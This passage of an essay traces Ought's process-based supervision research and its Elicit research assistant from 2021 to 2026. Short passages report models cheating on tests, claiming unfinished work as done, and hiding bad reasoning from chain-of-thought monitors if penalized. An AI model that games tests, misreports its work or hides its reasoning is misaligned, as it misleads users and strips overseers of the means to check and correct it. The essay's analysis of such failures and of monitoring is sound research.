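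Rounding removes small errors in passing information along, but not errors of reasoning. If a model describes a non-randomized trial as "randomized", the next step receives that mistake unchanged. Discrete symbols also don't have to be readable, as R1-Zero's mixture of languages suggests. So the argument gives developers a practical reason to keep models reasoning in something like text, which at least gives people something to inspect, but not a reason to train each step separately.

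Labenz was not fully convinced. People don't think in words when they catch a ball, he said, and someone with an equally good sense of how proteins fold would probably use that sense instead of reasoning in words. He also noted that image generators improved greatly once developers built them into language models, because a written description can't capture a face. Stuhlmüller, who said he was not an expert on the question, agreed that continuous representations might be better for protein dynamics but doubted that they would be better in every domain.

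### Whether trouble makes people switch

Ought thought its work could still be useful if outcome-based systems took the lead. If early advanced AI systems caused trouble, it would probably become clear that supervising process was better, and people would likely switch to it for the most important and high-stakes uses. They could do so only if somebody had already learned to build good process-based systems, which is why Ought started in 2022.

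Leading models have caused some trouble by cheating on tests and claiming to have finished work they haven't done. But developers have responded with fixes that are easier than switching to process-based systems. OpenAI credited GPT-6 Astra's better behavior to changes at several stages of its existing training, and Anthropic added workflows around its models. As long as such fixes help enough, a company has little reason to give up the training methods that made its models capable.

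There is also a safety argument against supervising these models' reasoning directly. Labenz said that plans for keeping advanced AI under control depend heavily on reading models' chains of thought. If developers penalize bad thoughts during training, a model may learn to hide them and still behave badly. As far as he knew, the companies therefore try not to train on the chain of thought. He wondered whether they could instead reward a systematic account of the reasoning in the final answer.

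Stuhlmüller pointed to the record of what a model did as evidence that is harder to fake. If the record shows that the model never opened a paper's methods section, its conclusions can't rest on that section, whatever appears in its written reasoning. People can inspect such records without training on them.

Ought's prediction has therefore been about half right. When models cause trouble, people do add explicit, checkable processes, but they add them around models trained on outcomes. A much worse accident might persuade developers to change the training too. They would then need a process-based alternative that was nearly as capable, and if Stuhlmüller is right, the large labs do little even to evaluate process.

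## How Ought built Elicit as a test case, 2021 to 2023

Elicit was Ought's attempt to build such an alternative for one kind of work. It had to be useful enough for researchers to choose it and run on steps that people could understand and supervise. Its design also had to be able to take on harder tasks as models improved. Ought called these aims "fundamentally intertwined" because it bet that the process-based design would also make the better product.

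### Why Ought chose literature review

Researchers suited the test because they often care as much about how a conclusion was reached as about the conclusion, and because they are quick to report mistakes. Before Elicit could help with literature reviews, about 30% of the researchers who signed up said that was what they most needed help with, by far the most common answer.

The more important reason was that experts had already written down how to do the job. In a typical systematic review, two people read the titles and abstracts of 1,000 to 10,000 publications and keep about 50. Two people then read those in full and decide which to include. Ought could copy these steps and compare Elicit's results with finished reviews. It could instead have trained one network on many research questions and their finished reviews to write a review from a question, but it dismissed this as a way to produce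 "legit-looking reviews".

Choosing literature review made the test easier. Nobody has a procedure that explicit for setting policy or company strategy, so somebody would have to work out the steps before a machine could follow them. Success at literature review is therefore weak evidence that the approach would work on the tasks Ought cared about most.

Ought also hoped to learn how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. If a novice using Elicit could reproduce an expert's judgments, the same methods might later help people check an AI that outperforms experts. Alignment researchers call this kind of experiment "sandwiching", because the model's ability lies between the novice's and the expert's.

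None of this required a product with users. In August 2022, a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum asked why Ought didn't work directly on alignment. Ought answered that its earlier experiments had suffered because the choice of tasks was arbitrary. It could have studied decomposition on essays, exam questions, movie reviews or forecasts, and when an experiment failed, it couldn't tell whether the cause was decomposition or a bad choice of task. Ought said that real users would determine which tasks mattered.

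Ought admitted that its product and research goals could conflict. An impressive research result may be useless to customers, and the best fix for a product problem may be to use a bigger model, from which researchers would learn nothing about alignment. Ought thought it would find it harder to choose well between these goals if it were a for-profit company. Elicit became one a year later.

### One question through the pipeline

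In their OECD essay, Byun and Stuhlmüller use the example question "What is the impact of creatine on cognition?" Creatine is a supplement popular with athletes. Ought published a description of the whole pipeline as of April 25, 2022, so readers can follow such a question through about ten subtasks.

Elicit first dropped common words such as "the" and "and" from the question. It sent the remaining keywords to Semantic Scholar, a free database of scientific papers, and received the titles and abstracts of the top 1,000 results. Babbage, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, ranked these by relevance to the question. T5, a language model that Ought had fine-tuned for the task, then ranked them again, and Elicit kept the top eight.

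The models could rank only the papers that the keyword search had found, though Ought advertised that this ranking could find relevant papers that shared no keywords with the question. A paper on "phosphocreatine and working memory" might never have reached the models. Ought knew about the problem and was building a search engine that would compare meanings instead of words across 200 million abstracts and 66 million full papers.

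The eight papers became the rows of a table, and other models filled in the columns. Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, read each abstract and wrote one sentence on what it implied about creatine and cognition. Ought first labeled this column "Answer to your question", then changed it to "Takeaway from abstract" because the old label sounded too strong and didn't make clear where the answer came from.

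If the user asked a yes/no question, such as whether creatine improves memory, another fine-tuned copy of Davinci classified the takeaway by the answer it suggested. A much simpler program identified randomized controlled trials from the words a text contained, regardless of their order.

Users could add columns for details such as the number of participants, the intervention and the dose. For some of these, Ought gave GPT-3 written instructions to answer in one phrase or sentence, to include only what the extract supported, and to state that the paper didn't mention the information if it really couldn't answer. For others, including the dose, Ought fine-tuned Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3.

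When a user opened a paper, Elicit also looked for criticism of it. Ada, the smallest version of GPT-3, ranked the citations to the paper, and a fine-tuned Curie picked those most likely to criticize the paper's methods. Ought saw this as a partial defense against confirmation bias, since a tool that makes papers easier to find also helps users find only papers that agree with them. For similar reasons, Ought chose not to rank heavily cited papers higher.

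A user could also star the papers that looked most useful and ask for more like them. Elicit then collected the papers they cited and the later papers that cited them. Researchers already did this by hand, starting from a few results in Google Scholar and following the references.

This design was close to the process-based end of Ought's spectrum. Each model had a job that a person could check by reading an abstract, and the models weren't all trained together to please users. But the pipeline left out the hardest parts of the iron-supplement review. Elicit could show the sample size and the type of study, but it couldn't judge whether one paper was more trustworthy than another, and it summarized bad studies the same way as good ones. The user also had to draw an overall conclusion from the eight takeaways. Ought told users that Elicit "helps with, but does not automate, literature reviews".

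### Running the tasks in order

Splitting a job into many model calls makes it slow if the calls run one after another, and in 2022 the largest models took more than a second per query. So Ought built an engine that treated the workflow as a graph, in which each task points to the tasks whose results it needs. Engineers specified only these dependencies, for example that writing takeaways depends on ranking, and the engine scheduled the tasks across its computers.

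A task can start as soon as the last of its inputs is ready. With enough computers, task *i* finishes at time

*T*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ + the largest *T*ⱼ among the tasks *j* that it depends on

where *t*ᵢ is the time the task itself takes. Suppose that search and ranking take three seconds in total, and that Elicit then fills five columns for eight papers with calls of 1.5 seconds each. The 40 calls would take a minute in sequence, but all of them depend only on the ranking, so the engine can run them together and finish the table in 4.5 seconds. Elicit also displayed results as they arrived, starting with the papers' titles.

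Parallel computing reduces the wait but not the number of calls to pay for. It also doesn't reduce the work of creating a new task. For each one, Ought's staff had to decide what data they needed, write reference answers, hire contractors to produce training examples and others to evaluate the results, and improve the contractors' instructions. Ought believed that decomposition could compete with end-to-end training only if adding a new workflow became almost effortless. In 2022 it had not yet reached its ideal, in which someone would type "categorize whether this study is a randomized controlled trial" and a mixture of models and contractors would plan, build and check the new step.

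Ought also planned to automate decomposition. Its staff had designed the steps of the literature review, and every question went through the same ones. Under the plan, Elicit would propose a procedure for each question, which the researcher could edit before it ran. For a question about caffeine and longevity, it might search for the 1,000 most relevant papers, keep randomized trials published after 2015, and discard those on animals or with fewer than 100 participants. The researcher could then change a cutoff or look into any step that seemed wrong.

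### From a double-blind study to a single paragraph

When Yonatan Cale asked Ought for a typical task that a small model would do, he wanted to know what the lab meant by "well-specified". James Brady, a member of the staff, answered with a question researchers often ask about a trial and broke it down roughly like this:

- Was this a double-blind study?
  - Were the participants kept from knowing who got the real treatment?
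    - Did the trial use a placebo?
      - Which parts of the paper discuss one?
        - Does this paragraph describe a placebo?
    - Could participants tell whether they had received it?
  - Were the researchers kept from knowing too?

Cale had asked for a vision rather than a working feature, and Brady's outline was only partial. The system uses its answers about single paragraphs to answer broader questions. If a paragraph describes a placebo, the system can check whether participants knew who received it, then combine that answer with what it finds about the researchers.

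Combining answers from many paragraphs can make a system unreliable even when the model is very accurate on each one. Suppose a paper has 60 paragraphs and the model wrongly reports a placebo in 2% of the paragraphs that don't mention one. If the system concludes that there was a placebo whenever any paragraph gets a yes, and the errors are independent, it has a 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%, chance of being wrong about a paper with no placebo. The remedy is to check the best candidate paragraphs again.

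The choice of questions can also be wrong. Some double-blind trials compare two drugs in identical capsules, with no placebo. A system that required a placebo would misclassify these trials even if it read every paragraph perfectly. A supervisor could notice this error by reading the outline, but not by checking the answers for individual paragraphs.

### Teaching one step not to make things up

In late 2021, Ought used the one-sentence takeaways as a case study in making a single step reliable. It had started with few-shot prompting, putting a few worked examples in the model's input without changing its weights. The results were often irrelevant or hard to understand, and some contained hallucinations (claims the abstract didn't support).

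Ought then became one of the first users of OpenAI's service for fine-tuning GPT-3 on a customer's own examples. With fine-tuning, the takeaways became more relevant and easier to read, but at first the model hallucinated more. Ought did not explain why, but one plausible reason is that people who write example answers draw on what they already know, so a model that imitates them learns to add facts from outside the abstract.

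Ought repeatedly fine-tuned the model on better datasets, which reduced the hallucinations without making the takeaways less relevant. The version that Elicit used in April 2022 had been fine-tuned on about 2,000 sets of questions, abstracts and takeaways. OpenAI reported that fine-tuning had made Elicit's results 24% easier to understand, 17% more accurate and 33% better overall than prompting. These figures don't measure how often the takeaways were still wrong.

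When a reader of its April post raised the danger of a wrongly extracted number in medicine, Ought replied that imitating good examples had brought misrepresentations down to about 10%, "which is obviously still unacceptable". At that rate, if errors were independent, a table of eight takeaways would contain at least one misrepresentation 57% of the time. Ought advised users to treat Elicit's output as 80 to 90% accurate and to check it against the paper.

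Because Elicit's steps were separate, Ought could see which one was failing, collect examples for it and improve it without retraining the search. But breaking the work down did not by itself make the failing step trustworthy, even though a person could check it in a minute.

Ought expected to need several further methods, including training on human preferences, having several models vote, and training a separate model to check that the abstract supports each takeaway. It also proposed breaking that check into parts by generating ways a claim could be wrong and testing each one. The team pursued this approach in 2023 under the name Factored Verification.

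### ICE and the Primer

A program that makes hundreds of model calls is hard to debug, because a wrong answer at the end may come from any of them. Ought built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE) to help with this and released it as open-source software in the fall of 2022. It announced the release on LessWrong in *A Library and Tutorial for Factored Cognition with Language Models*, dated September 28. On its own site, Ought (2022) said the release was meant to help others contribute to process-based supervision, and reported that ICE had been useful in its work on Elicit.

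ICE records every step of a program as it runs and displays the steps as a tree in a web browser. A developer who gets a strange answer can click on any step to see its inputs, its output, its code and the exact text that the model received. ICE doesn't show what happens inside the model during a call.

Programs in ICE consist of recipes, which break a task into subtasks, and agents, which do the subtasks. An agent can be a model or a person. According to Ought's *Interactive Composition Explorer* (2022), a recipe's overall answer should be good if a person did each step well in isolation. Agents get no information about which recipe is calling them and keep no memory from one subtask to the next. Ought's safety argument relied on the same restriction.

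The same recipe can run with a model, with a person, or with a person who sees the model's answer as a suggestion. If people answer every subtask well and the final answer is still bad, the problem is in the recipe, and a better model won't fix it.

The *Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022), a tutorial that Ought released with ICE, teaches programmers to write recipes. One example builds the lower levels of a system like Brady's. The program has to identify the study population in a paper about giving antibiotics to young children in Africa. It asks a model, for each paragraph in parallel, whether that paragraph answers the question. The abstract's opening paragraph gets only about a 2% probability of doing so. The program then gives the three most promising paragraphs to a model and asks who the study population was. The answer correctly identifies children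 aged 1 to 59 months but breaks off while stating their minimum weight.

Another example, based on Christiano's idea of amplification, returns to creatine. When asked directly about creatine's effect on cognition, GPT-3 answered that it had been shown to help people with Alzheimer's disease and other forms of dementia. The recipe instead prompts the model for subquestions, has it answer each one separately, and uses those answers as background for the main question. With one round of subquestions, the model answered that the evidence was mixed. When the subquestions had subquestions of their own, it answered that the effect was inconclusive.

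These answers are more cautious, but the example is weak evidence that decomposition makes them more accurate. The model drew all the background from its own memory, without consulting any papers. It also contradicted itself, describing the evidence on creatine and cognition as mixed in one subanswer and claiming in another that creatine had been shown to help both patients and healthy adults. One subquestion was about the "benefits" of creatine, which presupposes that there are some. In Elicit itself, the takeaways came from abstracts that the user could read.

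The Primer also includes recipes for checking answers. GPT-3 gave a probability of 99% that 2 + 2 is 4. But for a word problem about sharing 96 cookies among 16 people, it gave the correct answer, 6, a probability of only 7%. When the answer came with its reasoning, the probability rose to 32%. Stuhlmüller and colleagues therefore added a recipe that checks each line of the reasoning separately, much as OpenAI's annotators later did by hand.

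At the time, Ought was using this kind of decomposition to judge the quality of evidence in randomized trials, with separate tasks for the placebo, the blinding procedure and how many participants stuck to the treatment. The 2023 technical report *Iterated Decomposition* describes that work. ICE was still experimental software, and Ought warned in the documentation that the interface might change at any time.

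### How many people used it

By April 2022, after about seven months of work on the literature review feature, more than 1,500 people were using Elicit each month. Over 150 of them used it on more than five days a month, and 60% of each month's users had also used it in an earlier month. In a survey that February, 45% of respondents said they would be "very disappointed" if Elicit went away, above the 40% that technology companies often aim for on this question.

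In August 2022, Ought reported that Elicit had about 10,000 monthly users, out of more than 45,000 people who had tried it, and that it had grown entirely by word of mouth. Users told the lab that Elicit saved them one or two hours a week. In September 2023, when Elicit became an independent company with $9 million in seed funding, it reported that more than 200,000 researchers used it each month.

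These numbers show that Elicit met a need, but not that its process-based design was the reason. Byun and Stuhlmüller wrote in 2022 that Elicit was the only research assistant built on large pretrained language models. Its users were therefore mostly choosing between Elicit and keyword search, not between Elicit and an end-to-end system that did the same job. They might have been just as happy with an end-to-end system. Some may also have used Elicit because it was free.

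Popularity is an outcome measure too, and a poor one for a tool whose errors are hard to notice. A researcher who saves two hours may not notice that one takeaway misstated the paper's abstract. The February survey also suggests that people used only part of the pipeline. Respondents rated Elicit most useful for finding papers and defining research questions at the start of a project, and less helpful for understanding papers or conducting systematic reviews, where the detailed steps matter most.

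In April 2022, Ought described Elicit's effect on the world's reasoning and its value as a demonstration of process-based machine learning as "understandably small". It proposed better tests, such as asking whether experts could distinguish reviews made with Elicit from reviews made without it, or running a randomized trial in which only some researchers got the tool. By August, Ought said it would "probably" run the trial at some point.

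### Whether Elicit was alignment work

Some people who had admired Ought's early experiments did not see how a literature search tool related to alignment. One Effective Altruism Forum reader wrote that Elicit seemed really cool but didn't feel very related to alignment, and asked someone to argue that it was.

Stuhlmüller replied that there were two connections. First, Elicit tested whether people could build powerful AI through decomposition. At every stage, Ought would push this approach as far as current models allowed and try to match or exceed what end-to-end training could do. Second, Elicit would contribute to differential capabilities by making AI more useful for research on policy and safety.

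Another reader offered a more modest defense, arguing that some engineering methods often work well even though their theoretical assumptions are constantly violated, while others fail despite sound theory. So building Elicit could show which worries about alignment were overblown and reveal problems nobody had noticed.

The reply explains why Elicit was relevant in principle, but its first part depends on a comparison that Ought didn't make with the product. Testing whether decomposition performs as well as end-to-end training requires building both kinds of system and trying them on the same questions. The 2022 pipeline also did little that was hard to supervise, since any careful reader could check a takeaway against its abstract. Ought learned a great deal from it about engineering such systems, but much less about controlling an AI that knows more than its supervisors.

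### The worry about speeding up AI

A better research assistant helps all researchers, including those who make AI more powerful. When Ought summarized its plans on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2022, a commenter asked whether Elicit might speed up their work more than that of safety researchers. The commenter also worried that Elicit would make companies, armies and governments more competent without making them more careful.

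Stuhlmüller expected Elicit to reduce the risk of catastrophe overall, even if it also contributed something to AI capabilities. He thought it would lead to more and better thinking about risks and draw the field toward an approach that is easier to align. He argued that Elicit would have to be extremely useful for its effect on capabilities to be a worry, and that it should then be extremely useful to safety researchers too, so the benefits would grow along with the harm.

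That answer is incomplete, because an equal boost to both kinds of research still brings powerful AI sooner. Governments and other institutions, which Elicit might not speed up as much, would have less time to prepare. Stuhlmüller's reply therefore holds only if Elicit helps safety research more, or makes people noticeably wiser about how they use AI.

He said that Ought would focus on supporting safety researchers but was "not doing this very well today". A user commented on the LessWrong post that much alignment research appeared on online forums that Elicit didn't search. The user had nearly given up on Elicit for alignment research but had found it far more useful for general machine learning. In the 2023 funding announcement, Elicit listed OpenAI among the companies whose researchers used the tool, but didn't say what they used it for.

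Stuhlmüller hoped that easy access to good reasoning would help careless actors foresee the consequences of their actions. The commenter remained uneasy, pointing out that important institutions rarely act on serious risks, such as pandemics, even when they can predict them reasonably well. This objection seems right, if limited, since better information helps only people who want to use it. Stuhlmüller answered that Ought's view was a guess, and that Ought would change its plans if the harms turned out to outweigh the benefits.

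### From existence proof to alignment windfall

Ought also hoped that others would copy Elicit. Brady wrote in August 2022 that alignment research had identified many dangers to avoid but lacked alternatives that were both safer than the usual approach and competitive with it. Elicit was meant to be an "existence proof" that such an alternative was possible for certain complex tasks. Other developers would then adopt the approach "because it's in their self-interest, not because it's safe".

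In 2024, after the spin-off, Elicit's staff developed this hope into a general account of companies' incentives. People in the field often call the extra cost or lost performance of making a system safe an alignment tax. An alignment windfall, by contrast, is an investment that a company expects both to help align very powerful AI and to improve its own finances within the next 3 to 12 months.

The argument is that startups search quickly for anything that makes money and face strong pressure to cut costs, so they will tend to avoid alignment taxes and seize alignment windfalls. But they look only a month or two ahead and keep their discoveries secret, so a good approach can go unnoticed. Regulation can make unsafe approaches more expensive, and public demand can reward safe ones, much as Volvo built its reputation on crumple zones and airbags. Elicit would contribute by finding a windfall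 and publicizing it.

Factored cognition was Ought's main example of process-based machine learning. Elicit's customers stake their reputations on the claims they take from it, so an answer that only sounds plausible is of little use to them. The company argued that making the product valuable was therefore the same as making it truthful and transparent, so it didn't need separate teams to build the tool and to make it reliable.

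The incentive is real, but customers will pay for accuracy only where they can notice errors, and for visible steps only where they inspect them. If nobody checks a misleading summary, the company loses nothing, at least for a while. Ought had wanted to prevent this kind of gaming, and the market doesn't prevent it automatically.

Elicit's staff also counted reinforcement learning from human feedback as a windfall, because it turned raw language models into products people wanted to use. It made the models more helpful and less offensive. But it trains a model on people's judgments of its output, and in 2022 Stuhlmüller had warned that such judgments can't distinguish a model with good intentions from one that is faking them. This example makes the windfall idea less reassuring, because a method can be profitable and improve visible behavior without solving the problem that worried Ought.

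Dividing a literature review into small steps was nearly necessary with GPT-3, because the model could read only about 2,000 tokens at a time, or some 7,000 characters, and often made things up when it wasn't given a source. The commercial case for small steps was therefore strongest when models were weak. Once a single model could read whole papers accurately, the same steps might seem like unnecessary overhead.

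## What Elicit kept, changed and dropped as models improved

By the time models could read whole papers, the nonprofit Ought had spun off Elicit as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. In the spin-off, which took place in September 2023, Ought sold its intellectual property to the new company and kept a stake in the business. Most of the staff moved to the new company.

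Three directors, Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, made the decision. None had a conflict of interest in the new company, and they had help from nonprofit lawyers and an independent valuation. Christiano knew the research well, since factored cognition had come from his proposal. The directors thought the sale would let Elicit raise money and grow, and that the stake made the deal sensible for Ought too. They expected Ought to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume work if Elicit returned profits to its investors.

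From then on, the main test of Ought's ideas depended on a company that had to sell a product. The directors also thought it might be important to keep AI's ability to help people answer hard questions "as advanced as technologically feasible at any moment in time". Process-based design suited that goal well while the best models needed small steps, but less well once the best models were reasoning models that had learned from final answers.

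At first Elicit repeated Ought's position almost unchanged. In October 2023, it wrote that it used process supervision and favored "bounded components over large black-box models". It promised to demonstrate process-based systems to users, other companies and the labs that train models. It bet that such demonstrations, together with regulation and self-regulation, would make process-based systems dominant.

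### From a fixed workflow to research agents

Elicit's 2022 literature review tool took every question through the same steps. Elicit's *Introducing Notebooks* (March 2024) announced a more flexible interface, where a user could run several searches on one page, pool the papers, filter them, ask about them in a chat and summarize the ones that seemed useful. The work was still divided into small steps, but the user now chose their order.

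In February 2025 the company launched two products and raised $22 million to expand beyond academia. Systematic Review guided a researcher through each step, while Reports produced a research overview automatically. Stuhlmüller later described Systematic Review as a fixed flow of searching, summarizing, screening, extracting and writing.

Meanwhile, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had shown how much models could gain from reinforcement learning on final answers. Elicit's *Against RL*, from January 2025, predicted that the method would keep improving and astonish people, but called reinforcement learning "at best an intermediate step, and at worst an incredibly unsafe dead end" for building safe superintelligent systems. It argued that reinforcement learning learns little from each example, pushes models away from reasoning that people can read, and encourages gaming.

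The company gave an example from its own work, in which a new feature fails to attract users. A person investigating might ask whether the design was bad, users never wanted the feature, or it ran worse than the prototype. If tests of the prototype had already ruled out a bad design, the person learns not to blame it. Reinforcement learning would make all the choices that led to the failure less likely, including the good ones. The company wanted what it called System 2 learning, in which a system deliberately works out what the evidence justifies changing.

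It did not know how to build this. One suggestion was to let the larger system learn while the language models inside it stayed fixed. A developer could then use models trained on outcomes without relying on outcome-based training for everything else. Elicit was about to use such models much more.

In March or April 2025, the company began rebuilding its product around agents. Byun told The Cognitive Revolution that the aim was to keep the transparency and consistency of the old workflow without losing the flexibility and power of the new models. A design that was too loose would be unreliable for important decisions, while one that was too rigid would fall behind general methods that improve with more computation, a pattern known as the bitter lesson.

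In December 2025, Elicit released a test version of its first research agents (Elicit, 2025). If a user asks for a comparison of competing drugs, for example, the agent first asks what the question should cover, which sources matter and what form the result should take. It then turns the request into "a systematic program" and runs it. Besides papers, it can search regulatory documents, clinical trial data, press releases and product labels. The user can ask for changes or a new analysis in the same session.

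In September 2026, Elicit turned its older tools for finding papers and extracting data into skills inside the agent, according to its change log (Elicit, 2026). Users could still choose the fixed procedure, and in May of that year the company had adapted its systematic review product to PRISMA 2020, a set of guidelines for reporting such reviews.

### How the 2026 design works

The agent writes its plans in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language made for one kind of job. In a summary of a talk that Elicit gave at its developer conference, Anthropic (2026) describes one component that writes the plan, another that interprets it, and a "quiver of models" that does the individual tasks. AI Learning's *Trustworthy Agentic Workflows with a Custom DSL*, a write-up of the talk by James Brady, gives more detail. The language is a restricted version of Python called AshPL,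 and a question passes through these stages:

1. A Claude agent, the curator, reads the question and writes a program. It doesn't search for papers or read them.
2. The software checks the program. If it contains a forbidden construction or an undefined function, the curator has to redraft it.
3. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program exactly as written.
4. When a line calls for judgment, such as whether a paper is relevant, the interpreter sends that task to a model suited to it.
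5. The interpreter adds every action to a permanent log.

For example, a toxicologist might want to know whether a drug damages the heart. In simplified form (this is an illustration, not a program from Elicit), the plan could be:

```
papers   = search("heart damage from drug X", limit=100)
relevant = [p for p in papers if screen(p, "measures heart function in patients")]
rows     = [extract(p, ["dose", "patients", "heart damage"]) for p in relevant]
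answer   = write_report(rows)
```

The second line makes the interpreter send each of the 100 papers to a screening model. If 40 pass, the third line produces 40 extraction tasks. Including the search and the report, the total is 142 tasks. A chatbot working alone might read 30 abstracts and write a plausible report, but the interpreter has to send all 100 papers for screening.

The language is deliberately "Turing-incomplete", meaning it can't express every possible computation. In particular, it can't express loops that run forever. People can also see every kind of step before a program runs, but not the number of extraction tasks, which depends on how many papers pass screening.

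The interpreter stores each result under a label computed from the function and its exact inputs, and reuses that result if the same task comes up again. Suppose the toxicologist also wants the patients' ages. The interpreter reruns the 40 extractions and the report but keeps the 100 screening decisions. If it screened the papers again, a few decisions might change, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The toxicologist then couldn't tell whether the report had changed because of the ages or because it covered different papers. Brady's term for avoiding this is "iteration fidelity". Reusing the stored decisions also preserves any mistakes in them.

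Dividing the work also lets the company pick a model for each task, so it doesn't have to accept one model's weaknesses across the whole job. Stuhlmüller said that when the company compared two leading models, Claude Opus 4.5 extracted data more accurately, but the evidence directly supported more of Gemini 3 Pro's claims.

### What the program guarantees

Byun said the benefit was being able to run a process over 10,000 documents and know that document 9,999 gets the same treatment as document 5. She said no other model could guarantee this. But the guarantee comes from putting the repetition in code, which other companies can do too. In the same interview, Stuhlmüller said Anthropic's workflows seemed to have similar properties.

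As evidence that ordinary research agents lack this guarantee, he cited the test in which chatbots asked to analyze about 100 papers on a cancer drug's toxicity reported that they had not analyzed them all. He had given Elicit the same task. He blamed the chatbots' training, which rewards output that looks right to someone who doesn't check.

He called the test anecdotal and didn't say how many papers each system had read. A chatbot's admission that it skipped work is also weak evidence alone. Stuhlmüller said later in the interview that models are "easy to push around", so a model might say so when questioned suspiciously even if it had done the work. A log of the files it opened would show whether it had. The test does illustrate the practical problem well, since a user who has only the report and the model's answers can't tell whether the model did the work.

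Elicit's program guarantees that the stated steps run on every document, but not that they are done well. If a model extracts the wrong dose from 2% of papers, a run over 10,000 papers will contain about 200 wrong doses. Following a bad instruction consistently can also make its effects worse. In the example above, the screening criterion is that a study measures heart function "in patients", so the screen might exclude every study of healthy volunteers, while a careless human reviewer would probably have let a few through.

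The program can also carry out a poor plan correctly. The search returns at most 100 papers, so the interpreter would miss a report of heart damage in the 101st. The automatic check finds errors in the code but doesn't show that the steps would answer the question. A toxicologist who reads the program could notice both problems, which is an advantage over a plan hidden inside a model. But noticing what is missing takes more expertise than following four lines of code.

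This design keeps some of Ought's protection against hidden aims. The curator can act only by writing a program that people can read, and a model that screens one paper needs no information about the others. But the workings of each model are still opaque, and the log records only its inputs and outputs.

### The commitments of 2022

Ought and Elicit published enough about their plans to allow a comparison. In the table, "no longer mentioned" means only that Elicit's 2026 announcements and interviews don't repeat the commitment. Product announcements are written for customers, so leaving an idea out of them isn't evidence that anyone decided to abandon it.

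| Commitment in 2022 | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Train each part separately on human demonstrations or feedback | Changed openly |
| Rely on small models | Changed openly |
| Avoid tuning the parts together on final results | Changed openly for the underlying models; no longer mentioned for Elicit's own system |
| Have staff design the steps, then let the system do it | Kept |
| Use process to train models | Changed openly, mostly to checks while the system runs |
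| Publish research and tools | Kept for evaluations; no longer mentioned for open-source tools |
| Demonstrate a safe design for advanced AI | No longer mentioned |
| Reach yearly product milestones | Schedule no longer mentioned; several goals reached late |

#### Training the parts

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), the main part of its essay on supervising process, described separate networks, each trained on human demonstrations or feedback. In 2022 the company needed such training to get usable one-sentence takeaways from GPT-3. In June 2026, Stuhlmüller said the company still did some fine-tuning, but mainly to run tasks efficiently at scale and no longer to teach models new behavior.

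Elicit still tests the parts separately. In July 2026, it traced its design to factored cognition and described blocks for search, screening, extraction and reporting, each "validated on its own". Separate testing makes it easier to find a faulty step. But it affects what a model learns much less than separate training does, because the tests only let Elicit accept or reject a model that has already been trained.

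Elicit also changed the size of its models, and now uses a capable model to direct the work and smaller ones for simpler tasks. Stuhlmüller's reason was that running the largest model on every task would waste money. Ought had wanted small models partly because they leave less room for hidden reasoning. Using them for simple tasks may still have that benefit, but the model that plans the work is now among the largest available.

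#### Final results and process

In its 2022 plan, Ought wrote that it was "generally not training machine learning models end-to-end using outcome data". Elicit has since adopted models from companies that do train on outcomes, as Stuhlmüller acknowledges. Elicit can use these models without tuning its own parts together. In June 2026, he said the company was not training a foundation model or further training one to improve its reasoning about hard-to-verify tasks.

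Two statements from that August make this less clear. In its change log, Elicit wrote that "models are trained on BioDecisionBench", its new test of reasoning about drug development. In the launch announcement, it described a "proprietary harness trained to avoid reasoning mistakes". A harness is the software around a model, including its instructions and tools, so the two statements could refer to quite different kinds of training. Elicit didn't explain in either place how the training worked.

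Elicit's *BioDecisionBench* is a test of 40 tasks drawn from 26 cases in which reasoning went wrong in the life sciences. It measures, among other things, how many of the important considerations a system raises in its advice. Scoring the finished advice would be closer to grading with a rubric than to Ought's supervision of separate steps, even though the score rewards reasoning and not a drug's eventual success. If Elicit adjusts the whole agent to improve that score, it is doing some of the joint optimization that Ought wanted to avoid, whereas rewarding each step separately would be a return to the original plan.

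The role of process has changed more clearly. In April 2026, Elicit still listed process supervision among its techniques, but its most recent example was "explicit research programs", which make it easier to check how a model reached an answer. The August announcement similarly promises "process verification". Such checks can catch a model that skips papers, but they don't change whatever in its training makes it inclined to do so.

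#### Who designs the steps

The curator now breaks down each question itself, roughly as Ought had planned. Its programs closely resemble the procedure Ought imagined in 2022 for a question about caffeine and longevity.

People still design procedures. Since September 2026, teams have been able to save a research process as a Skill, for instance to judge evidence by criteria they set in advance. Elicit also supplies Skills that follow common industry practice. Skills are useful when a company needs the same procedure every time, and they let an expert examine a plan once instead of examining a new one for every question.

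The main difference from the original idea is how the planner learns. Ought expected it to learn from people who demonstrated good plans or gave feedback on them, but the curator is a Claude model, so most of its planning ability comes from Anthropic's training.

#### Public research and safety

Ought still presents ICE on its website as a demonstration of how to build process-based tools. Elicit's list of blog posts from September 2023 to November 2026 includes work on catching hallucinations, automatic evaluation and search, but no open-source successor to ICE. Brady explained the new design in a public talk, but the company calls the harness itself proprietary. Other developers can copy the general idea, but they can't inspect Elicit's version to see how well it works.

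The safety goal is the hardest to find in recent material. In 2022, one of Ought's two criteria for success was that Elicit would expand people's "understanding of safe AGI architectures". The company made a similar promise in October 2023. By January 2025 it was arguing for System 2 learning, which it didn't yet know how to build. The 2026 announcements present the agent as a tool for better decisions, not as a model for building advanced AI safely.

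The company still discusses AI risk. In his April 2026 investor update, Stuhlmüller described existential risk from misaligned AI and said society was not on track to deal with such dangers in time. He thought society could either slow the development of more capable models or use early AI systems to speed up planning, institution-building and regulation. Elicit would contribute to the second option, and planned to establish itself in health economics before expanding into policy and government.

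This keeps the differential capabilities half of Ought's case, in which AI helps people reason about difficult decisions. The other half was that the way Elicit was built would itself be an example of safer AI. A company can help people reason without building its AI that way, and most of what Elicit announced in 2026 concerns helping people reason.

#### The milestones

Ought's plan had a goal for each year until 2025, when it became more open-ended.

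| Year | Goal | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Be the best literature review assistant and demonstrate complex reasoning through decomposition | Literature review tool; ICE and its tutorial in the fall |
| 2023 | Automate many research workflows, including exploration, planning and reading | Mainly search and summaries until 2025; research agents in December 2025 |
| 2024 | Let users automate their own research workflows | Notebooks in March 2024; Skills and scheduled Routines in September 2026 |
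| 2025 onward | Transform any task involving evidence, arguments, plans and decisions | Research Agent for high-stakes decisions in August 2026, mostly in drug development |

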